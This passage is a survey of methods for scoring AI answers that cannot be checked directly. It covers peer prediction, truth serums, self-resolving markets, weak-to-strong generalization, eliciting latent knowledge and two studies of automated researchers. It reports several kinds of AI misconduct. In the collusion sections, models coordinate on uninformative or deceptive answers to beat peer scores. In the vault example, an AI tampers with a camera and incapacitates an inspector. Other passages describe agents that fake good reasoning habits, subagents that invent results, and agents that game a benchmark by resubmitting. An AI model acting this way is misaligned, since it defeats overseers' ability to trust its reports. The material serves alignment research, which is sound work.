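Peer prediction has an advantage over rewarding matching answers when one answer is more likely from the start. Suppose surgery is good for 90% of patients. An expert who sees "bad" still thinks that surgery would probably help, and that a peer has a 62% chance of saying "good". If the asker rewarded matching, this expert would say "good". Peer prediction instead scores "bad" as a 62% forecast that the peer will say "good", and "good" as a 78% forecast. The expert does best by honestly saying "bad", because that forecast matches what the expert believes.

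This works only if the asker knows what the experts believed beforehand and how they revise their beliefs. If the asker wrongly assumed even odds, "good" would count as 68% and "bad" as 32%. The expert's own figure of 62% is closer to 68%, so they would say "good". Lehmann thinks these assumptions are unlikely to hold in most real applications.

### When everyone says "good"

At even odds, if both experts say "good" whatever they see, each report counts as a 68% forecast that the other expert will say "good", which is now certain. Each expert therefore loses only (1 − 0.68)² = 0.102, less than half their average loss when both are honest. Neither gains by becoming honest alone, because an expert who sees "bad" and says so loses 0.462. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because neither expert has a reason to change and the reports contain no information about the patient.

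People find such equilibria in practice. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers repeatedly played a simple peer prediction game and could see what each combination of reports would pay. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while workers on a fixed fee were more truthful. The experiment favoured the fixed fee because the game was easy to exploit and honest reporting took no effort. But training also repeats a game many times, so models would have many chances to learn to coordinate in the same way.

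Audits can remove the equilibrium, but the peer score means they must be more frequent or carry larger penalties. Suppose the asker audits a fraction *a* of answers and imposes a penalty *P* for each wrong answer found. If the peer always says "good", an expert who sees "bad" does 0.36 better on the peer score by also saying "good", but this raises their chance of being wrong from 20% to 80%. Honesty is then the better choice only if 0.6*aP* is greater than 0.36. If 5% of answers are audited, the penalty must exceed 12. Without the peer score, any penalty would be enough for an expert who had already examined the patient.

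### Prelec's Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, does not require the asker to know the experts' initial beliefs. Each expert answers the question and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Honesty raises an expert's expected score because an expert who sees "good" takes this as a sign that others see it too, and so expects "good" to be more common than the group predicts on average.

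The score for giving answer k is

ln(xₖ / yₖ),

where xₖ is the share of experts who gave that answer and yₖ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. In a large honest group, if surgery is in fact good, 80% say "good" while the mean prediction is 58%, so "good" earns 0.31. "Bad" has a share of 20% against a prediction of 37% and earns −0.62. An expert who saw "good" is only 80% sure that surgery is good, so they expect 0.13 from saying "good" and −0.43 from saying "bad".

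If experts collude so that everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone will, the actual and predicted shares are equal and each answer scores ln 1 = 0. Honest experts do better on this part of the score. But each expert also receives a proper score for the prediction itself, where colluders do better because their predictions are perfect, while honest experts lose 0.13 on average. If both parts count equally, honest experts and colluders both average exactly zero, so honest experts score higher only if the predictions count for less. Experts who agree to swap the words "good" and "bad" always score the same as honest ones.

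The scheme needs a fixed list of possible answers. The original version also needs a large group, but later versions work with two or three people. In all versions, the experts must start from the same beliefs, although the asker doesn't need to know what those beliefs are. Lehmann notes that people in published data sets often start from very different beliefs.

Most experiments on the truth serum tested the effect of telling participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the scoring. This usually made answers more accurate, but the same assurance would presumably have worked with any hidden formula. In one experiment, Weaver and Prelec gave no such assurance and only showed participants their scores. The participants claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on. This experiment is closer to the training of a model, which also receives scores without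 an explanation.

### Comparing answers across many questions

With many similar questions, the asker can measure how often two experts would agree by habit or chance. One scoring rule adds 1 point when their answers to the same question match and subtracts 1 when one expert's answer matches the other's answer to a different question. In the running example, honest experts agree on the same question 68% of the time and on different questions 50% of the time, so they average 0.18 points. Experts who always say "good" score 1 − 1 = 0, and those who guess without looking also average 0.

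The questions must be similar enough to compare, and the experts must have nothing else to coordinate on. Suppose two models say "good" whenever a question has an even number of words, which is true of half the questions. They agree on every question but match only half the time across different questions, so they score 0.5, almost three times what honest experts score. A clinic could collect thousands of comparable questions about eye surgery, but a developer assessing a new kind of AI system might have very few.

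Consistent relabelling is also a problem here. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that no peer prediction scheme can rule it out without prior knowledge of the experts' beliefs. The paper also shows that relabelled reports are as informative as honest ones. If each question has only two possible answers, a few questions with known answers would be enough to work out which label means what.

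In their own mechanism, the asker learns the experts' beliefs over successive rounds. In each round, the asker uses earlier reports to estimate how the experts' observations are related, then sets payments that make honesty the best choice under every possibility still consistent with the estimate. As the estimate improves, the asker can pay less. The asker pays more in total than one who knew the beliefs from the start, and this excess grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore roughly doubles the total excess, so the average excess per round falls by about half.

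Han and colleagues assume that the tasks and the experts' abilities stay the same on average, and that experts ignore how their current reports affect later payments. A model's abilities change during training, which violates the first assumption. An expert that plans ahead would violate the second, and could misreport early on to distort what the asker learns. Han and colleagues tested the mechanism only in numerical simulations.

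### Markets that settle on a later forecast

A prediction market normally pays forecasters once the outcome is known. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose one that needs no outcome:

1. Experts arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability.
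3. The last forecast takes the place of the outcome, and each expert earns more the further they moved the market towards it.
4. The last few experts receive a flat fee instead.

An expert who changes the forecast from q to q′ earns

r ln(q′ / q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q′) / (1 − q)),

where r is the last forecast. Someone who moves the market from 50% to 80% earns 0.39 if it closes at 94%. If every expert simply repeats 50%, they all earn nothing, so the uninformative equilibrium is no longer attractive.

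The flat fee exists because an expert near the end could influence the forecast that determines their pay. Suppose the market forecast is 90% and each expert's signal is right 60% of the time. An expert who sees "good" should raise the forecast to 93%, which earns 0.006 on average. If only one more expert follows and believes the report, lowering the forecast to 86% earns 0.009, because the false report also lowers the last forecast. If many experts with independent information follow, the last forecast ends up close to the truth, and the same false report loses 0.021 on average.

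The less each later expert knows, the more of them are needed. Srinivasan and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gap between an expert's honest forecast and what that expert expects the last forecast to be. By their formula, keeping this gap below one percentage point takes 21 further signals that are right 80% of the time, or 149 that are right 60% of the time.

The experts must also start with the same beliefs, reason perfectly, and each have some private information that is independent of the others' given the true answer. Ordinary prediction markets rely on nearly the same assumptions, but they pay according to a real outcome, so a shared mistake eventually costs the forecasters money. A self-settling market pays according to the last expert's forecast, and that expert may share the mistake.

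In a related experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Lehmann also reviews, 1,284 online participants made ten forecasts each. Some earned more the better they predicted what a group of highly skilled forecasters would say. These participants were more accurate than those whose pay didn't depend on accuracy, and about as accurate as those paid on the real outcomes. But they had good reason to think that the skilled forecasters would be close to the truth. An asker who scores one model's answers against another's cannot assume this about the second model.

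### Peer prediction with language models

A written answer to an open-ended question is hard to compare with another, because two good answers may share hardly any sentences. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a small language model as a scorer. It first estimates how likely expert B's answer is, then reads expert A's answer and estimates again. Expert A earns

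ln P(B's answer | A's answer) − ln P(B's answer).

An informative answer should help the scorer predict what other experts will write, including their mistakes. The scorer doesn't have to decide who is right. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) also tests a variant in which a model compares the information in two answers instead of calculating probabilities.

With the probabilities from the surgery example, an honest expert scores 0.066 on average. If both experts always say "good" and the scorer's predictions reflect this, seeing one answer doesn't change its prediction of the other, so each expert scores zero. A scorer that still put the chance of "good" at 50% before seeing the other expert's answer and 68% after would give each expert 0.31. The method therefore protects against uninformative answers only if the scorer's predictions stay up to date with how the experts actually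 answer.

Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions from 85 fields and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer score in each of 120,000 pairs. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the scoring model had only 135 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model used as an ordinary judge worked less well. The same training hardly changed a Llama model that had not first been trained on deceptive answers, so the experiment does not show that peer scores can teach a model something new.

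In separate tests, the researchers told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive. Ordinary model judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer scores still worked when it was more than 100 times the scorer's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak scorer cannot work out the answer itself, so it relies more on what it reads, and this increases the difference between an honest answer and a misleading one. The pattern was uneven, however, and in a test with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest one scored higher on 80% of questions when the scorer had half a billion parameters but on only 44% when it had 3 billion.

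The correlation between average peer scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect this is because models' starting beliefs differ more outside the sciences. That would be a problem for many open-ended questions, where such differences are common.

The basic guarantee requires all participants and scorers to share the same starting beliefs. A second theorem relaxes this if there are enough varied participants and scorers. The number needed depends on how strongly one answer can predict another and how far starting beliefs differ. Suppose each of these can change a probability by a factor of up to about 2.7, and there are four possible answers. To ensure with 95% certainty that lying gains at most 0.1, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many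 scorers. Fewer might be enough, but the training experiment used only four participants and one scorer.

The theorems also don't cover collusion. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter scorer, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. With a much smaller scorer, the results became mixed only when three were deceptive.

### When models make the same mistakes

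Peer scores are more reliable when experts make their mistakes independently, and there is evidence that language models often don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same answer. A model from Google and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although no public statement links the two models. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

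*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed 6 of 46 difficult science questions, and they were often confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample is too small for a firm estimate of how common such errors are.

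When experts share mistakes, an honest expert can score lower than one that copies its peers. Suppose an expert knows the right answer to every question, while all of its peers make the same mistakes on 20% of them. Under the rule that compares answers across many questions, with "good" and "bad" equally common, the expert scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 if it answers honestly and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if it copies its peers' mistakes. Training on this score would teach the best expert to repeat those mistakes.

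A scorer that reads whole answers might avoid this, because an expert who explains a common misconception helps the scorer predict that others will share it. Qiu and colleagues tested whether their method merely rewards similarity to the majority. It still favoured honest models when half the participants were deceptive, and when the participants came from different model families. But the deception came from the participants' instructions or earlier training, and the resulting errors may differ from a mistake that every model makes sincerely.

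Agreement between models can still be useful evidence when they make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had several models choose among 12 candidate solutions to each problem. On seven reasoning benchmarks, this was 0.5 to 20 percentage points more accurate than taking the most common answer among the candidates. The paper attributes the benefit to models making different errors. Mathematics may make this more likely, because a calculation can go wrong in many ways, whereas a multiple-choice question about law may have one tempting wrong option. When the question is whether an AI system is safe, there may be only two possible verdicts, and models trained on similar text could easily choose the wrong one for the same reason.

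### Agents with unknown aims and abilities

All of these schemes assume that experts care only about their score. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study AI agents that also care about outcomes and whose aims and abilities the designer doesn't know. The paper is marked as preliminary, and its applications are deliberately simple models that it doesn't test on real AI systems. Three of these applications use one agent to discipline another.

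#### Peer scoring with distinct beliefs

We can recast one example as a release decision. Two agents inspect an AI system that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If it is safe, neither finds a flaw, and if it is unsafe, exactly one of them does. Both agents want to release the system regardless, while the designer wants to release it only if it is safe.

An agent that finds no flaw believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other agent found none either, while an agent that finds a flaw is certain that the other found none. Because these beliefs differ, the designer can score each report as a forecast of the other agent's report. An agent that found no flaw expects to score 5/9 if it reports honestly and 1/3 if it lies. An agent that found a flaw expects 1 if it reports honestly and 7/9 if it lies. The designer scales up these scores until the gain from honesty outweighs anything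 the agent could gain by lying, cancels the agent's own benefit from release, and sets an unlimited penalty for disobeying the final decision.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that this method can produce any behaviour the agents are capable of. They assume that agents of different types have different beliefs about one another, that the designer knows what each type believes, and that rewards are unlimited. In general, the reward also depends on the true state of the world. The example avoids this because the agents want release whether or not the system is safe.

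The proof shows that honesty is an equilibrium but doesn't rule out other equilibria. In the example, one agent could always report a flaw and the other never report one. This is also an equilibrium, because either agent would lose by changing its report alone. The designer would then never release the system, which is the wrong decision half the time.

#### Coupled rewards

In another model, two agents can both see the right action θ, but each prefers an action that differs from it by a private bias. The designer knows only that the biases lie on a certain downward-sloping curve. For example, the second bias might always be the exact opposite of the first. The designer rewards both agents according to the difference between their actions. In equilibrium, this difference reveals the biases, and the rewards correct for them:

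a₁ = θ − (η/2)(b₂ − b₁) and a₂ = θ + (η/2)(b₂ − b₁).

Here b₁ and b₂ are the biases, and η is a positive number that the designer can make as small as they like. With biases of 3 and −3, the agents would normally miss the right action by 3 in opposite directions. If η is 0.1, they miss it by only 0.3, and the designer never needs to know θ.

The result depends on the designer knowing the curve that relates the two biases. If both biases were 3 but the designer still assumed they were opposites, the agents' actions would be identical, the rewards would correct nothing, and both agents would miss by the full 3. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to design rewards when the biases can vary independently.

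#### A weak monitor for a stronger agent

The last model has a strong agent that knows the right action and a weak monitor that doesn't. The monitor can see the strong agent's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning, but has a bias of its own. The right action is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the designer's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the right one. The table gives the expected loss when the monitor's bias is 0.1.

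| What the monitor may do | Strong agent's bias is 0.3 | Strong agent is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent or impose a default action of 0.5 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Limit which actions the agent may take | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Choose the agent's reward for each action | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor with full control over rewards makes the strong agent do what the monitor wants, so only the monitor's own bias remains. The result is much better if the strong agent is biased and slightly worse if it isn't. In this example, simple approval is best when the chance of a biased agent is below about 9%, and full control is best when it is above about 12%.

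The designer can do better by restricting the monitor to a prepared menu of reward schedules. Each schedule cancels one possible bias of the strong agent and makes an extreme action attractive if the agent has any other bias. Suppose the monitor chooses the schedule for a bias 0.1 lower than the strong agent's real one, to shift the agent's actions in the monitor's favour. Whenever the right action is above 0.9, the strong agent takes an extreme action that the monitor dislikes far more than it likes the shift. The monitor therefore does best by choosing the correct schedule, and the strong agent takes the right action.

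For this to work, the designer must know an upper limit on the monitor's bias, and the monitor must observe the strong agent's bias exactly. If the monitor honestly underestimates that bias by 0.1, the effect is the same as if it had lied, and the strong agent would take the extreme action about 10% of the time. If the limit on the monitor's bias is 0.1, that action must be above about 1.56, at least 0.56 away from any right action. The monitor's payoff must also depend on what the strong agent does, since a monitor rewarded only for its own score would have no reason to avoid the extreme actions.

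## Training on checkable questions and relying on transfer

Debate, audits and peer scoring are all meant to score answers to the asker's question more accurately. A developer can instead leave that question out of training, train the model on other questions whose answers somebody can check, and expect what it learns to carry over. For example, an adviser on eye surgery could train on thousands of cases in which specialists agree before advising a lorry driver on whether to have LASIK.

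Both skill and honesty have to carry over. The adviser must be able to work out a good answer to the new question, and it must report that answer even though nobody could catch it doing otherwise. If only the skill carried over, the asker could end up worse off, because a more capable adviser can write more convincing wrong answers.

### Broad training on checkable tasks

The simplest plan is to train on as many kinds of checkable task as possible and expect good judgement to follow. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that reinforcement learning on a widening range of mostly verifiable tasks will carry over to other fields. They think the fluent writing of current models is weak evidence of such transfer, because developers also train models on writing directly, using people's ratings or the model's criticism of its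 own drafts.

Transfer also seems uneven. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that models have still not mastered a test made up of trick questions, although they have mastered tests that are far more technical, in fields such as programming. The researchers see this as a sign that models often fail to question the premise of a request. For example, someone who asks which clinic to choose for LASIK may need an adviser who first asks whether they should have surgery at all.

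### A weak supervisor and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied transfer from flawed supervision. People will one day have to supervise models that know more than they do, so the researchers, who worked at OpenAI, used a small model in place of the person:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, which it did with many mistakes.
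2. They trained a much larger model on those labels.
3. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct answers.

They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Suppose the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 80% when trained on correct labels and 70% when trained on the small model's labels. The large model trained on the small model's labels has then recovered half of the gap between 60% and 80%. If it had copied the small model's answers, it would have scored 60% and recovered none of the gap.

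A student can do better than its supervisor because it already knows a great deal from its original training on text. The supervisor's labels only have to indicate which part of that knowledge the developer wants it to use. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 250 of 1,000 answers. If these mistakes follow no pattern, the easiest rule for the student to learn may be the correct one, which fits the other 750 labels. But if the supervisor approves every long answer, "long answers are right" is also easy to learn, and it fits the supervisor's mistakes as well.

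The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with up to ten million times as much computation as the smallest. On 22 sets of language questions, a GPT-4 model trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers added a training term that encouraged confident predictions, which makes it easier for the student to disagree with a doubtful label. But no method worked in every setting, and the results were poor for predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described the improvement on this task as nearly flat however large the student was. He cared most about this result because developers use such predictions to score open-ended answers. He took it as some evidence that training on human ratings will leave much of a stronger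 model's ability unused, but stressed that people differ from small models.

Later work helps explain when the method fails. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors that depend mainly on the quality of the supervisor and on what the student is trained to match. If training goes on too long, the student also learns the supervisor's mistakes. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a classifier to predict whether the strong model can already answer a question correctly, so that training can rely less on weak labels for those questions. A classifier trained on one set of science questions still worked to some degree on reading, common sense and mathematics. But it would be needed most on questions unlike any of these, where nobody could check its predictions.

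Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the real problem may be harder than their experiments. First, their student models had been trained on a great deal of text by people who could already answer the test questions, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to draw out. Second, future models will be very good at predicting how people think and where they go wrong, so a student trained on people's labels may easily learn to imitate people, mistakes included. A GPT-4 model, by contrast, was unlikely to have learned which mistakes a much smaller model would make.

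### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this danger with an imaginary vault. An AI system guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for the diamond's owner to understand. One part of the system, the predictor, computes what a camera will show after any series of actions, and the system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. If they do, the predictor's calculations must represent the tampering somewhere, because otherwise it could not have predicted the misleading video.

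The owner wants to ask the system whether the diamond is still there, so the developers add a reporter, a second output that answers questions using the predictor's calculations. They train it on simple scenes in which people can be sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly about scenes people cannot follow. The table compares two rules the reporter might learn.

| Scene | What people conclude from the video | Reporter that says what the system believes | Reporter that says what people would believe |
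|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Safe | Gone | Safe |

Training can use only easy scenes, like the untouched diamond and the open theft. Both reporters give the same answers on these, so they earn the same score no matter how many easy scenes are added. If tampering fooled the people who labelled two out of every 100 training scenes, training would favour the reporter that says what people would believe, because it would match all 100 labels while the honest reporter would match only 98.

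The same could happen to an adviser on eye surgery trained on specialists' verdicts. Suppose it detects a faint pattern in a scan that predicts a bad outcome and that no specialist would notice. It would warn the patient if it had learned to report its own estimate, but it would recommend the operation if it had learned to predict the specialists' verdict. In the second case, its record on past cases could still be perfect.

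More cameras would help only until the system found a way to fake their footage too. Christiano and colleagues worry that even if a person went to inspect the vault, a powerful enough system could incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself. They wanted a training method that would work in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could describe a plausible failure. Failing this demanding standard doesn't show that ordinary training would produce the dishonest reporter. They thought it plausible at first sight that translating the predictor's knowledge into words would be the most natural rule to learn. In December 2021 they hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem is hard.

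### Drawing out answers without labels

If people's labels teach a model to imitate people, a developer could try doing without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training questions, with no correct answers to start from. Their method looks for the set of labels D that maximizes

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I(D) counts contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then labels one question at a time, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if U rises. Early on it also accepts some changes that lower U, so it can escape a bad start.

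The researchers illustrate the idea with two claims, that lying is more harmless than honesty and that cheating on a programming test is more harmless than writing correct code, along with the reverse of each. A claim and its reverse cannot both be true, which leaves four ways to label them. Two of these favor honesty and cheating, or lying and correct code, which makes the labels hard to predict from one another. The other two are consistent, and the one that favors honesty and correct code better fits the model's concept of "harmless".

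The table gives the accuracy of models trained on such labels. CCS, an earlier method, searches the network's activations for a signal that satisfies simple rules of logic.

| Task | Model's own labels | Labels supplied by people or an answer key | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem right? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
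| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

The blog posts are the most interesting case because people scored only 60% on them. The model's own labels were far more accurate, although the task still had an answer key to measure them against. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet using a reward model built from such labels. On average, it did about as well as a version trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, but it was better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming. Another Anthropic reward model scored both versions, so a preference it shares with people could have affected the result.

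The method cannot find a standard that the model has no reason to think of. The researchers decided to prefer any poem that mentions the sun but asked a model only which of two poems was better, and it did no better than guessing. Similarly, the model can learn how bad a LASIK patient would find halos only by asking.

Coherent labels may still describe the wrong thing. Contradictory answers can't both be true, but they also can't both be what a sensible expert would believe, so consistency alone doesn't show which of these the labels track. In the vault example, "the diamond is there" and "people would think the diamond is there" each produce a consistent set of labels. The results on common misconceptions are encouraging, because a model that labelled popular beliefs as true would have scored badly. But the model had probably read corrections of those misconceptions, and no corrections exist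 for mistakes that everyone still makes. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to check whether the model has understood a concept as they intended.

### Grading habits of inquiry

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to*, Joshua Clymer (2025) answers objections like Wentworth's to outsourcing alignment research. He proposes that human graders assess how an agent investigates a question instead of the research it produces. He thinks people who cannot judge the research may still recognise good ways of finding things out. A grader could check whether an agent changes its mind when the evidence changes and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. This resembles rewarding the steps of an argument, but the grader looks for habits that should be useful on any question.

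Developers would choose questions on which graders have few opinions, so that graders don't reward answers for agreeing with them. Clymer prefers asking how student loan policies will affect university enrolment to asking whether guns should be legal. Developers would train several agents under slightly different conditions. When the developers have to decide whether to release a model, the agents would do the equivalent of many months of human research, debate the question and give a combined answer.

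Someone considering LASIK could already apply part of this by checking whether an AI adviser explained what would change its recommendation and acknowledged what remains uncertain after the trials. But an adviser can do both and still quote a wrong figure. Training could also teach it to display good reasoning habits without using them, for instance by "changing its mind" about small points so that a predetermined conclusion seems carefully reasoned.

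Clymer recognises this problem. He thinks that if an agent can become skilled enough to research hard questions, the remaining doubt is whether it will report what it finds. An agent that learned to make its reasoning look reasonable would score well in training and could later tell politicians what they wanted to hear about the minimum wage. His proposal works only if the agents mostly try to do their job from the beginning and keep doing so, perhaps by watching one another for signs of trouble. He doesn't expect them to be free of bias and thinks they need only reach better conclusions than people would.

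In the comments on Clymer's post, one reader pointed out that a capable agent could tell original research from work that people know how to evaluate, unless developers withheld so much knowledge that the agent became much less useful. If an agent can tell the difference, its honesty on gradable questions is weak evidence of its honesty on other questions. Another comment distinguishes using AI systems to speed up research from deferring to their conclusions. Agents without interesting ideas of their own might still greatly speed up experiments while people decide what the results mean. Clymer wants agents whose conclusions developers can accept, which requires much more trust. He reports no experiments, but he proposes withholding everything published after 2020 and testing whether the agents can rediscover later results.

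### Why a training proxy needs validating

All of these plans use a training proxy, an easier task that stands in for the one that matters. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Skill at the proxy might well carry over, since an agent that predicts these results accurately may have learned what drives the behaviour of other models. But the proxy covers only behaviour in those tests. If a model can pass them while being dishonest elsewhere, an agent may predict every result correctly and still design experiments that miss the dishonesty.

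Their general argument is that developers can find out whether skill has carried over from the proxy to the true task only by measuring performance on the true task. Developers use a proxy because they cannot do that reliably, so they need either a theory that predicts what training on the proxy will produce or a better way of evaluating the true task. The existing theory of weak supervision is far from enough, because its guarantees depend on assumptions about the supervisor and the student that nobody could confirm for a question without known answers.

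Transfer can still save checking, as Bowkis and colleagues partly argue in a footnote. A developer has to score every answer used in training but needs to evaluate only enough answers to find out whether a training method works. Suppose training takes 100,000 answers and a panel of specialists charges €1,000 to judge each one. Using the panel as the reward would cost €100 million. To distinguish a method that gives good advice 80% of the time from one that does so 70% of the time, the panel would need to judge about 300 answers from each, which would cost €600,000. During evaluation, the panel can also take weeks over an answer, which would be far too slow for a reward signal.

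The reply reduces the number of evaluations, but the panel has the same limits as auditors. Specialists can share a misconception, and a few hundred answers provide little evidence about rare failures. The evaluation also gradually becomes a score to optimize if the developer keeps using it to choose between methods. Suppose 150 methods all give good advice 70% of the time and the panel judges 300 answers from each. By luck alone, the highest-scoring method will appear to give good advice about 77% of the time.

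Some easier checks don't require known answers. In his talk, Leike suggested taking an answer of unknown quality and deliberately adding a flaw. The altered version is almost certainly worse, so a model with good judgement should prefer the original. It is difficult, however, to make the added flaws resemble natural ones. Bowkis and colleagues propose comparing training proxies on research finished after a model's training data ends, which could also serve as a test of debate. Older models are useful for this because more research has been finished since their data ends, but a proxy that works on them may fail on more capable models.

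### Two tests of automated researchers

Current models have been trained extensively on checkable tasks, so their performance on open-ended research gives some indication of how much of that training carries over. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a table of data differs from the kind a model can handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own computation, further credit for experiments and web access. One of each paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the result.

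The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their initial ideas resembled those of the original authors. But their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours on weak evidence, then argued that the detector it was supposed to build could not exist. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their computation budget unused.

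The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism, and these reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later identified. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over. A reliable AI reviewer could supply a reward signal for research, but this experiment cannot show that the reviewer was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

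The agents' honesty was more reliable than their judgement. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results, and the agents gave up attractive claims when their experiments did not support them. Subagents invented or misreported results in five cases, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught each one.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, but for a very different kind of research. Each team had to reduce one known fault in a small model, such as sycophancy, deception or giving in to manipulated requests. Three to five public tests measured each fault. An agent's score was based on the share of the possible improvement it achieved on each test. The shares were combined using a geometric mean, so an agent that achieved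 90% on two tests and nothing on a third scored zero. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, shared their results and could train a model in about half an hour. Methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

The agents made progress on all ten faults. In every case, their leading method also improved results on a test they had never seen, and the selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over. This supports the case for broad training, but the evidence covers only transfer from one measurable test to another.

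The best methods also outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The study found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

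Both studies used the same model, so a difference in basic abilities cannot explain the different results. The agents did well when they could see from a number, within the hour, whether an idea had worked, and badly when they had to judge for themselves whether an experiment was convincing. One would expect this if training on checkable tasks had taught them engineering and persistent search but much less about judging research. However, the studies also differ in their tools, questions, number of attempts and standard of success. Chen and colleagues required an improvement on a benchmark, whereas Kirgis and colleagues required a paper good enough for a leading conference, which many human researchers fail to write.

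The progress on deception still leaves the diamond problem unsolved. The tests can penalise a model for stating something it knows to be false because the testers also know the truth. A model that learned to be honest only where people could check it would therefore pass. Chen and colleagues did not try to draw out a model's hidden knowledge, which they list among the harder tasks, and they warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

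Two rejected papers are also very little evidence about how often agents fail. An agent that succeeded on half of such questions would fail two in a row a quarter of the time, and the true success rate could be as high as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level. The logs add some evidence, since similar mistakes appeared in pilot runs and when GPT-5.6 Sol attempted one of the questions with different software. But the reviewers knew an AI system had written the papers, and they had their own preferred approach. Some members of the team were also already known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit, which they disclose as a possible bias.

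Neither study varied the training, so neither can show what training on checkable tasks contributed. To find out, a developer could train two copies of a model, give one many more checkable tasks, and have the original authors grade both on unpublished questions. If the extra training raised the share of acceptable papers from 10% to 30%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 60 papers from each copy. Each paper would need a grader who had already spent months on the question.
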